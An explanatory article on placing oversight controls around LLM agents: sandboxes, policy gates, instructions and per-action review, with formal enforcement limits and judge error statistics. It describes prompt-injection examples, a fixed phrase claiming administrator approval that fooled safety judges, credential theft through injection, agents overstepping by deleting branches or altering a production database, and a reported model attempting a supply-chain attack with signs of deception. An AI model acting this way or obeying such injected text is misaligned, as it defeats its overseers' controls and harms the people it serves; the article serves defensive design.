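# Where to place oversight controls on LLM agents: environment, policy, specification and per-action review

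## Agents, tool calls and the four places for a control

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model requests an action, such as a search or a bank transfer, and uses the result to choose the next one. It continues until it judges the work finished or needs input from a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) contrasts this with a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, and with a fixed script. An agent acts with someone's accounts, files and money, so the people who deploy it need ways to limit what it does. They can set limits in four places: the environment the agent runs in, policy rules that code checks at each tool call, the specification of what the agent should do, and a review of each action before it runs.

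The model is only one part of an agent. It runs inside a harness, which United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes as the software and configuration through which the model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and maintains state. The agent's actions take effect in the environment, which includes mailboxes, files, networks and bank accounts. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), for the model, the harness, the environment and the user or institution that delegates authority. Changing H or E changes what the agent can do even when M stays the same, so the same model can be harmless in one firm and dangerous in another.

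Take a small firm that gives an agent its office mailbox and a payment account. The agent has five tools: one searches and reads mail, one saves a draft reply, one sends a message, one looks up a supplier in the firm's records, and one pays an invoice. The owner wants to rule out three harms:

- The agent sends private data, such as an employee's salary, to an outsider.
- The agent pays out more than a daily cap, say €2,000.
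- The agent sends any message after the owner has revoked its access.

Preventing the leak requires judging what a message contains and who will receive it. Enforcing the cap requires a running total, since ten invoices that are each acceptable can together exceed it. Revocation has to take effect at once, even in the middle of a task, but it requires no judgement about content.

### One tool call, from request to effect

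Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay the printing company's invoice from this morning. The money moves in five steps:

1. The harness sends the model the owner's request, the firm's standing instructions and a description of each tool with the arguments it takes.
2. The model answers with a request to search the mailbox. The harness runs the search and adds the invoice to the conversation.
3. The model emits a new request: the name of the payment tool, with the payee, the account number and an amount of €480.
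4. Code in the harness reads those arguments and calls the bank's interface, using a credential that the firm has stored.
5. The bank moves the money and returns a receipt, which the harness passes to the model. The model then calls another tool or writes the owner a closing message, which ends the loop.

At step 3, nothing has changed at the bank yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a structured request that other software carries out. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on choosing safe actions for agents, calls the moment between proposal and execution the "commitment point". A gate is any component that can stop the call at that point.

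However, the firm cannot put its own gate in front of every action. Anthropic's servers run some tools, including web search and code execution, and normally report the operation to the customer's software only afterwards. One approved call can also start a program that keeps acting without further requests.

### The four places on that path

The daily cap shows how the four places differ, because the owner could put it in any of them.

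| Place | Who decides | When | On what information | The cap in this place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment control | Whoever sets up accounts, networks and file access | Before the agent starts, or on revoking access | The agent's general role, nothing about the particular call | The owner tops the payment account up to €2,000 once a day |
| Policy rule | The rule's author; code applies the rule | In advance, with a check at each call | Tool name, arguments and recorded state | Code refuses a payment that would lift today's total above €2,000 |
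| Specification | The author of the instructions; the agent interprets them | Before the task, with an interpretation at every step | Everything in the agent's context, including incoming mail | The standing instructions tell the agent to stay under €2,000 a day |
| Per-action review | A person, or an automated reviewer (a model that takes the person's place) | After the agent proposes a call and before it runs | What the approval prompt shows, plus what the reviewer already knows | The owner approves or denies the €480 payment |

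OpenAI (2026) describes a similar separation in its own use of Codex, its coding agent. A sandbox, a closed-off area for running code, determines where Codex can write and whether it has network access. Credentials stay in the operating system's keyring, rules allow or block particular commands, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval.

A gate's position also limits the information available to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) works through a case close to the firm's data leak. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a line asking for salary information to be sent to an outside address. If the assistant proposes that email, a wrapper around the mail tool can read the recipient but cannot distinguish this message from one the user wanted.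 A gateway at the mail service receives a valid credential and an external address, so it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. A guard inside the harness can trace the request to the invitation and refuse it, but calls that take another route bypass the guard. This is a worked design with no experimental test.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and derived which of them each of eight gate designs would check. A plain gateway in front of remote tools checks one route and receives the full content of each request. The harness's permission system checks five. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13, but it receives only low-level events, such as a file being opened, with no indication of which tool or session caused them.

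The same team then replayed 15 actions from four of the routes on working systems. A gateway and harness permissions, used together, checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. Using all three controls would have left only one action unchecked, a network message. "Checked" here means only that the action passed through a gate, whether or not the gate would have made the right decision.

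### Where the borders run

The same rule can be a specification, a policy rule or an environment control, depending on how it is implemented. Many coding agents read an instructions file in the repository (the folder that holds a project's code), such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. A line in that file forbidding pushes (uploads of changes) to the main branch is a specification, which the model reads and will usually follow. If a proxy, a program that relays all traffic to the code host, blocks such pushes, the line has become a policy rule. If the agent has no credential for pushing, the restriction is an environment control, and the agent cannot push regardless of what the file says.

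According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules, while text in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md affects only which actions the model attempts. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes prompting as lowering the rate of violations and access control as removing whole categories of action.

Relying on a limit that the specification states but the environment does not enforce can go badly wrong. Anthropic has reviewed cybersecurity tests in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet.

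A control is a policy rule if its decision depends on what the call contains or on what came before it, and an environment control otherwise. This test is needed because a server's credential check, like a policy rule, is code that runs at each call. A mail server that rejects a revoked credential treats every message alike, so its check is an environment control. A filter that compares the recipient with a list of customers is a policy rule. Claude Code's permission settings can produce either effect. A deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's context, whereas a deny rule with a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. Anthropic warns that a rule on the text of a shell command is not a security boundary around the program, because a differently written command can run the same program. It recommends a sandbox for limits that must not depend on the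 command's text.

It also matters who can change a rule. A policy rule in a file that the agent can edit is hardly stronger than a specification. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a check between the agent's tool client and the system that holds the data. The party responsible for the data sets the maximum permissions at that check. A second policy can narrow them for one agent, but the agent's builder cannot use that policy to exceed the maximum.

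Some rules require a person's approval. If the firm requires the owner's consent for payments above €500, the threshold is a policy rule and the owner's answer is a per-action review. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* concludes from such cases that human approval is not a mechanism in its own right, since a policy has to determine when to ask and what to show. But the paper also grants that a person who knows the context can exercise judgement that no policy function can replicate, which is reason enough to count review separately. The kind of control also depends on what triggers the question. Anthropic gives the example of an instruction never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. This is a specification as long as the agent itself decides whether to ask, but it becomes a gate when code holds the submission until the user answers.

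When a model interprets written rules in each case, the control is per-action review by an automated reviewer, not a policy rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a reviewer, a classifier that compares proposed actions with more than twenty block rules in plain language. The classifier never receives file reads and edits inside the project, because fixed code allows them first. Claude Code's Plan Mode is instead a control on the specification, because the user edits and approves a plan before anything happens, when no particular call is waiting for a decision.

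### Four causes of harmful action

Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Its design is based on four reasons an agent might do something dangerous.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. For example, a user asks the firm's agent to chase a late delivery, and the agent also pays the supplier a deposit to speed things up. Anthropic's internal incident log contains real cases of this overreach. One model deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another tried to change a live production database.

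An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges the blast radius, which is the most damage it could do with the access it has. For example, it might send a salary sheet to forty suppliers because it mistook their mailing list for an internal one.

Prompt injection is an attempt to divert an agent from the user's task by hiding instructions in content the agent reads. For example, an incoming invoice contains a line telling the agent to forward the last ten messages to an outside address, and the agent complies.

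A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent might send mail from a second account to keep working after the owner revokes its access. Anthropic wrote in its description of auto mode that it did not currently see misalignment in practice. A later test, run by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, makes that harder to say. The Record reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, on its own initiative during the test. The institute urged caution and said that its test design had enabled the incident "to some degree", but it also found signs of "potentially deceptive behaviors".

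How well a specification works depends heavily on the cause of the trouble, because the agent has to read it correctly and try to follow it. Clearer instructions can prevent overreach and some honest mistakes. They are weaker against an injection, which adds conflicting instructions to the same context, and a misaligned model may disregard them. Limits outside the model do not depend on its motives. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of credentials that never enter the sandbox, so nobody can steal them from there, whether the trouble starts with a user, the model or an attacker.

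### Four measures for comparing the places

Coverage is the share of harmful actions a control sees and can judge. Determinism means that the same call in the same recorded state always gets the same decision. A guarantee is a statement about every possible run, or a bound on risk, that holds under stated assumptions. Human attention is the number and difficulty of the decisions a control leaves to people, and longer tasks demand more of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action in long and complex chains, and proposes that they decide at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

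## What coverage, determinism and a guarantee mean

Coverage can fail because a harmful action never reaches the control or because the control wrongly allows it. Suppose 80% of the harmful actions that the firm's agent attempts reach a gate, and the gate wrongly allows a tenth of those. The gate misses the 20% that never reach it and another 8% that it wrongly allows, so its miss rate is 28%. Improving the gate's accuracy alone could not bring that rate below 20%.

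Computer security has worked on the seeing part for more than fifty years. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson set three requirements:

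- The monitor must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny as the monitor.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and that nothing bypasses it.

A commercial system of the time failed the last two requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system ran with that check suspended while it handled input and output for the program. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check. An LLM falls much further short of the size requirement, since nobody can test it on every input. The harness around it can contain a small checker, but the second requirement is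 then the hard one to meet, because actions can take effect by other routes, as in the replay by Toyoda and colleagues.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned similar ideas into design principles. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. If a gate checked the owner's permission only at the start of a task, the firm's agent could keep sending mail after that permission was revoked. They also recommended listing what is permitted rather than what is forbidden, because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something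 through that nobody notices in normal use.

A gate is deterministic if it always makes the same decision given the same request and the same recorded state. A deterministic gate can still allow a €480 payment in the morning and refuse the same payment in the afternoon, because the day's recorded total has changed. Systems that include a language model often lack this property, even when their operators turn the randomness down. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran an agent and its automated reviewer at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model pick its most likely output each time. On the same 389 test episodes, four attacks got past the gate in one run and nine in another.

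A deterministic control can make the same mistake every time it is given the same input. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which generic monitoring rules, applied to recorded agent runs, flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. Repeating the test on the same runs would give the same results.

### Rules that a gate can enforce on every run

The strongest guarantee covers every possible run, whatever the agent proposes. Only some rules allow such a guarantee, and the distinction between those that do and those that don't comes from work on ordinary programs.

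A trace is the sequence of actions that a system takes. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) distinguishes two kinds of requirement on traces. A safety property prohibits some "bad thing". A trace that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after finitely many actions, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, so every finite beginning can still be continued into a trace that satisfies it. The paper proves that every requirement on single traces is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

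"Never pay out more than €2,000 in a day" is a safety property. The payment that lifts the total to €2,030 breaks it, and a smaller payment afterwards does not undo that. "Every payment is eventually confirmed by the supplier" is a liveness property. Even after a week without confirmation, one may still arrive, so the log never proves a violation.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break the policy. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has to decide after a finite number of steps, without knowing the rest of the run. With a pure liveness property, an acceptable continuation always exists, so the monitor never has grounds to stop the program.

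One of his examples is close to the firm's case. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop acting altogether. The firm could use a similar substitute for a guarantee by blocking any new payment to a supplier who has not confirmed the last one. That is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it, but it does not produce the missing confirmation.

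A gate still cannot enforce the original rule after a deadline is added. "Confirmed within three days" is a safety property, since any violation can be identified at the end of the third day. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why this is not enough, distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. It cannot enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because it cannot prevent the tick that breaks the rule. Being a safety property is therefore necessary for enforcement but not sufficient.

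The firm's data leak raises a different difficulty, because whether information has flowed from one place to another depends partly on what the system would have done had the information been different. A single trace cannot show this, so Schneider excluded information flow from the policies that a monitor can enforce exactly. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as his example of forbidding any sending after a file has been read. For the firm, this might mean blocking outside mail once the agent has opened the payroll folder, which would also block much harmless mail.

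Even that rule depends on coverage. Schneider points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that whoever writes the rule has to identify them all.

### Sound and transparent gates

A gate that blocks everything never breaks a safety property, so a useful definition of enforcement must also account for what is lost by blocking. In Ray's model, a gate checks the actions that have already taken effect and the agent's proposed call, then allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray also assumes that effects are irreversible, as when an agent sends an email.

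A gate is sound if no stream of proposals, however hostile, can lead to a violation. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a stream that complies with the policy. Blocking everything is sound but not transparent, and allowing everything is transparent but not sound. Ray's main theorem identifies the policies for which a deterministic gate can be both. Leaving aside policies that permit nothing at all, they are those that meet two conditions:

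- The policy is a safety property.
- A register automaton, using the information available to the gate, can recognise every sequence of actions that has not yet broken the policy.

A register automaton is a simple machine with a finite set of states and a fixed number of slots for stored values. Ray's version also has counters, which can include one for each recipient.

If both conditions hold, building the gate is straightforward. The automaton runs alongside the agent, and the gate blocks exactly the calls that would put the automaton in a bad state. The gate is sound because the automaton never enters a bad state, and transparent because a compliant agent never attempts a call that would lead to one.

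Conversely, if a policy is not a safety property, no transparent gate can soundly enforce it. Such a policy forbids some endless trace whose every beginning is also the beginning of a permitted trace. A transparent gate has to allow each step, since the agent may be on a permitted trace, and so it allows the whole forbidden one. Ray shows that this holds even if the gate makes random choices.

The daily cap meets both conditions. The automaton keeps today's total, s. When the agent proposes a payment of v euros, the gate blocks it if s + v exceeds 2,000, and otherwise allows it and adds v to s. After payments of €480, €900 and €500, the total is €1,880. The gate would then block a payment of €150, which would bring the total to €2,030, but allow one of €120. Ray's own example has a separate cap for each recipient, which requires a counter for each recipient and day. In both versions, the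 date has to come from a clock that the agent cannot set, because a new day starts a new counter.

Revocation is simpler and needs only one flag in the automaton. The owner's revocation sets the flag, and the gate then blocks every attempt to send. Neither check depends on the wording of a message or an invoice, so an injected instruction can change what the agent proposes but not the rules these two gates apply.

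The guarantee is exact, but it holds only if every payment passes through the gate and the recorded amounts are right. It also covers only the rule as written, so a payment of €1,900 to a fraudster satisfies the cap.

The confirmation rule fails, as expected from Schneider's result. In other settings, the rule can be enforced by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. But a gate in Ray's sense has to decide on each payment when the agent proposes it. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may have stopped a sequence in which the confirmation would have followed.

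Ray also asked whether software could check a set of rules before anyone uses it. A basic check is whether the rules ever forbid anything, since a mistyped rule might not. If rules can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can answer that question for every set of rules. In a more limited rule language, where counters only rise and each is compared only with fixed numbers, a program can always answer it, though perhaps slowly. Spending caps, rate limits and revocation fit within the limited language. Rules in either language can be enforced, so the firm could run a rule set that no tool can check in advance.

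### When the rule depends on a judgement

"Never email private data to an outsider" also looks like a safety property, because a sent message cannot be recalled. Ray's theorem would apply to it if the gate always received a correct answer about whether a message contains private data. In practice, the answer comes from a classifier or a language model, which Ray calls a judge, and judges make mistakes. The guarantee therefore covers only the messages that the judge flags, and private data can still reach an outsider if the judge misses it.

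*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the same distinction to recommend hard, deterministic enforcement for policies with a concrete definition and statistical methods only for fuzzy ones. The paper uses the term "Pretty Please" request for leaving a precisely definable policy to instructions in a prompt.

A judge typically gives each proposed call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls that score at or above a threshold. The gate's miss rate is the share of harmful calls it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable calls it blocks. Raising the threshold lowers the false-block rate but raises the miss rate.

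Ray's synthetic judge produces normally distributed scores, centred on 0 for acceptable calls and 2.5 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Blocking calls that score above 1.25, halfway between the two means, misses about 10.6% of harmful calls and wrongly blocks about 10.6% of acceptable ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cuts the miss rate to 2.3% but raises the false-block rate to 30.9%.

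The information available to a gate determines the lowest false-block rate it can achieve at each miss rate, and these pairs of rates form a curve. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson published this result in 1933, and Ray applies it to gates. The best rule ranks everything the gate might observe by how much more likely it is with a harmful call than with an acceptable one, then blocks from the top of the list down until the miss rate is low enough. Any other rule with the same miss rate has to skip something higher on the list and block something lower, which stops more acceptable calls for the same number of harmful ones. A different threshold or an extra layer of software cannot beat this curve if it uses the same information.

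More information can improve the curve, but a particular model may be unable to use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. The calls and text in each pair were identical, but one instruction came from the user and the other from a tool's output, so only the first call was authorised. A judge given only the call can do no better than chance. When the source was visible, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked 96.7% of the pairs correctly (counting ties as half). One with 3 billion reached 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

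A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 85% of the violations in Ray's own set of 60 tool calls, with a false-block rate of 9%. On AgentDojo's injected goals it caught 54%, with a false-block rate of 10%.

### Risk over a whole task

Error rates for single calls say little about a long task until somebody multiplies them out. Let q be the share of proposals that are harmful, b the miss rate and H the number of steps. At any one step, the agent proposes something harmful and the gate lets it through with probability qb. The chance that this happens at least once in the task is:

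risk = 1 − (1 − qb)^H

Suppose one proposal in a thousand is harmful, the gate misses 10% of those, and the task takes 1,000 steps. Then qb is 0.0001 and the risk is about 9.5%, compared with about 63% without the gate. Reducing the risk to 1% would require a miss rate of about 1%. If the gate also had a false-block rate of 10%, it would stop about 100 acceptable calls during the task, even though the task would contain only one harmful proposal on average.

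The formula gives a higher probability of failure when an attacker is persistent. If every proposal is harmful (q = 1), a gate with the same 10% miss rate has a 65% chance of letting at least one through within ten steps.

Ray states that the formula is exact if each proposal has the same chance of being harmful, independently of the others, and the gate applies the same test at every step, with independent errors. The gate's decisions must also have no effect on what the agent proposes later.

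Real tasks can violate all of these conditions. One poisoned invoice may lead to a run of harmful proposals, and a judge that misses a certain kind of leak once will probably miss it again. Even without independence, the chance that at least one harmful call gets through is at most the sum of the risks of the steps, H × qb, or 10% in the example, as long as qb is right for every step. If harmful calls cluster, that chance may be well below the limit, but a task that goes wrong is then likely to go wrong several times. The last condition, that blocking does not affect later proposals, is a bigger problem, and it failed in Ray's experiments.

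### Thresholds that block everything

A firm that uses a judge can still guarantee a bound on average risk. Ray obtains this bound with conformal calibration, a statistical method for choosing a threshold from examples. The firm collects n harmful calls and has the judge score them. For a target risk δ over H steps, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)δ/H rounded down. The average risk over many tasks and many calibration samples is then at most δ, whatever the distribution of the scores.

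This bound holds only if the harmful calls in use resemble those in the sample, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. If the sample is too small, k rounds down to zero, and the only threshold that meets the target blocks every call. To avoid this with a target of 5% on a single step, the firm needs at least 19 harmful examples. For the same target over 1,000 steps, it needs at least 19,999. Calibrating on whole tasks instead of single calls removes the factor of 1,000, but the firm then needs a sample of complete tasks that resemble its future ones.

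Ray's test of 23 judges had too few attacks for useful calibration. The judges included small open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers. Each scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, made up of 97 legitimate user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The chance that a judge scored a random attack above a random legitimate task ranged from 66% to 86%. Calibration used half of the data at a time, so each threshold was based on fewer than 19 attacks. With a 5% target, all 23 calibrated thresholds blocked everything.

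That result reflects the size of the sample more than the quality of the judges, but looser targets also led to many legitimate tasks being blocked. With a 10% target, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8% of the attacks, and the statistical uncertainty was wide enough that the true rate could have been above the target. The judges received only bare instructions, without the history that a gate in a working agent would have. On Ray's own 60 tool calls, where violations were easier to recognise, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the 10% target while blocking only 3% of acceptable calls.

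An attacker can break the condition that the bound depends on. Ray added one fixed 16-token phrase to the text that the judges read. The phrase suggested that an administrator had already approved the request. With the threshold held at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. Gemma 2 9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges, including two Claude models, were inconclusive.

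In theory, the firm can allow for such tampering by calibrating to a stricter target. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, the bound on risk over H steps becomes δ + Hη. Over 1,000 steps, an η of 0.001 raises the bound to at least 100%, which makes it useless. The firm would also need to prove an upper limit on η that holds for every possible rewording, which it cannot do by testing a few phrases.

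### What the agent does after a block

Schneider's monitor ends the program when it detects a violation. A gate on an LLM agent usually blocks one call and lets the agent carry on, and the agent then looks for another way to finish its task. The agent's next proposal depends on what the gate just did.

Ray measured this by running a complete agent with a gate in place, not just scoring recorded text. The agent, a local model with 7 billion parameters, ran 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions.

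| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate cut successful attacks by more than 90%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it stopped nearly four calls in five and would have prevented many attacks even if it had picked the calls at random, so the drop is weak evidence that the judge could tell harmful calls from acceptable ones. The lighter gate's effect was not statistically significant across all the tasks. The two gates differ in both judge and threshold, so the comparison does not show that smaller judges are safer.

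Results also varied widely by type of task, which the pooled figures don't show. In the office tasks, which made up 560 of the 949 episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the strict gate still blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the messaging tasks, where the agent was easiest to mislead, the attack success rate fell from 23.8% to 2.9%. Ray notes that a small agent like this one completes fewer tasks than a leading model and is easier to hijack, so these percentages should not be applied to current products.

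To see whether the gate changed the agent's behaviour, Ray repeated the 389 episodes from the other three kinds of task and compared the outcomes pair by pair. He found that 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and five only with it. Blocking one call had led the agent to act differently, and another attack then succeeded. For the lighter gate the numbers were 29 and 22, so it caused nearly as many successful attacks as it prevented.

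Ray uses two imaginary systems that each take two steps to prove that nobody can detect this effect from the logs of an agent without a gate. In both systems, the first proposal is sometimes harmful, and if it is allowed, the second is always harmless. Their logs without a gate are therefore identical. After a block, system A proposes something harmless, while system B may propose something harmful again. A gate that must rule out all harm needs to block once in system A and twice in system B, and nobody could tell from the logs which system they had.

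An agent in a recorded run cannot adapt to the policy being tested. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) presents this as an advantage of replaying recordings, because every policy then faces exactly the same behaviour. Replay is a good way to compare how well policies recognise past attacks, but it does not predict how many attacks would succeed with one of those policies in force.

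Blocking unsafe actions can help or hinder useful work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that blocking individual unsafe actions does not automatically lead the agent to complete the task safely. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which deterministic gates raised task success. The calls they blocked would have silently corrupted the system's data and made the task unrecoverable.

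A gate can make better decisions if it takes its earlier blocks into account. Ray worked through a small model in which the agent makes a second proposal whenever the gate blocks the first. The second proposal always gets the same low risk score, but it is harmful 60% of the time if the blocked proposal had a high score and 2% of the time if that score was low. With the risk of harm limited to 5%, the best gate that uses its record of blocked proposals stops an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per task. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number stops 0.86, and the best gate with a single fixed threshold stops 1.14.

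## Environment design and what an agent can reach

A gate has to judge every call, and a blocked agent may try something else. An environment control acts earlier, by limiting what the agent can reach. If the firm's agent has no access to the payroll folder, no sequence of calls can leak its contents. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists typical limits: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, and no credentials except those explicitly granted. According to the paper, a sandbox works only if it mediates all relevant effects, a condition much like Anderson's second requirement.

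*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents, treats the two sides of the boundary separately. On the host side, controls protect the computer running the sandbox, for example from malware or deleted files. On the network side, they keep data in the sandbox from leaking out and protect other people's systems from the agent. Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile and has full control of everything inside the sandbox. The design is the same whether an injection or the model's own error made the agent hostile.

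### Processes, containers and virtual machines

A process sandbox is the lightest enclosure. The agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host, and the operating system's kernel limits which files and network connections they can open. Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the limits also cover any script or program that a command starts. The agent therefore cannot evade them by rewording a command.

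A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages containers), warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough to let a program escape its container. gVisor reduces this risk by acting as a second kernel between the container and the host. It handles the container's requests itself, which slows down programs that make many of them.

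A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker who controls the kernel inside still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. Small virtual machines called microVMs, which simulate only a few devices, start in the low hundreds of milliseconds according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). That is fast enough to make it practical to give every job its own machine, but it can still be too slow for very short jobs. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a 50-millisecond Python call, and aims to start a process sandbox in under 10 milliseconds.

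Containers provide weaker isolation than microVMs, but Prasakis does not settle how a process sandbox such as Seatbelt compares with either. The answer depends on which attacks the sandbox must withstand.

### Files, networks and credentials

An enclosure is of little use until somebody connects it to something outside. A file mount makes a chosen folder on the host visible inside the enclosure. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, offers three kinds of mount: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The software has to resolve links before it checks whether a path is permitted, because a link in a permitted folder can point outside that folder.

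Network limits usually depend on a proxy outside the sandbox that compares each destination with an allowlist, a list of permitted domains. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, built a strict version to test how coding agents work under company security rules:

1. The agent runs as an ordinary user and cannot regain administrator rights. The proxy belongs to the administrator, so the agent cannot change it or switch it off.
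2. A firewall rejects any connection from the agent's user that does not go through the proxy.
3. The proxy refuses every domain outside a list of 205 that developers commonly need, plus the model vendor's own address.
4. For a permitted domain, the proxy also checks the numerical address behind the name, so that the name cannot lead into a private network.
5. System folders are read-only, and the agent can write only to its working folders and a few caches.
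6. Before the agent starts, test programs attempt both forbidden and permitted operations. If any required result is wrong, the run is void.

File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that a hijacked agent could send out the keys to other machines if it had no network limits, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access if it had no file limits. In Davidovich and colleagues' set-up, the agent could still read files everywhere, so only the network limits protected secrets.

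Credentials should be kept outside the environment where an agent runs code. An early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service kept them in the same container as the code that Claude generated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker then only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment, and could use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic could have issued tokens with narrower permissions, but that would have relied on an assumption about what Claude could not do with them, and Claude kept getting more capable. Instead, it moved the tokens to a vault outside the sandbox. Claude now sends a tool call to a proxy, which fetches the credential from the vault and calls the outside service. *Tracekit Box* describes a variant in which the virtual machine holds only a placeholder. A proxy on the host machine replaces the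 placeholder with the real credential in requests to specified hosts, and removes the credential from any response.

This arrangement prevents theft, but an agent can still misuse a credential it never sees, because the proxy will make any call the credential permits. For the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic limited such misuse by adding a policy rule to the environment control. The proxy there checks whether a push goes to the configured branch.

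### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a different enclosure for each of its three main agent products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach | What the design costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, the chat product | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, new for each session | Temporary files of that session | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files |
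| Claude Code | A process sandbox on the developer's machine | Files to read, the workspace to write to, and no network by default | The user still has to judge some commands |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders that the user has mounted, and permitted domains | A full machine has to start, and security software cannot see inside |

In claude.ai, no code runs on the user's computer. The container has to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another, both familiar problems in cloud computing.

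A coding agent is much less useful without the developer's files and tools, so Claude Code has to run where they are. At first, it could read freely but needed approval for every write, command and network connection. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the prompts. Anthropic then added the process sandbox, where Claude can work largely without asking. Permission prompts fell by 84% because users could decide once which folders and domains to allow, instead of deciding on each command. That figure comes only from Anthropic's internal use and measures interruptions, not harmful actions. However, a process outside the sandbox still controls whether a command runs inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

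Cowork is for office workers, many of whom cannot judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their answers to permission prompts. In the original design, the entire agent ran inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's loop outside the machine and left only code execution inside, where the file and network limits still apply. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal.

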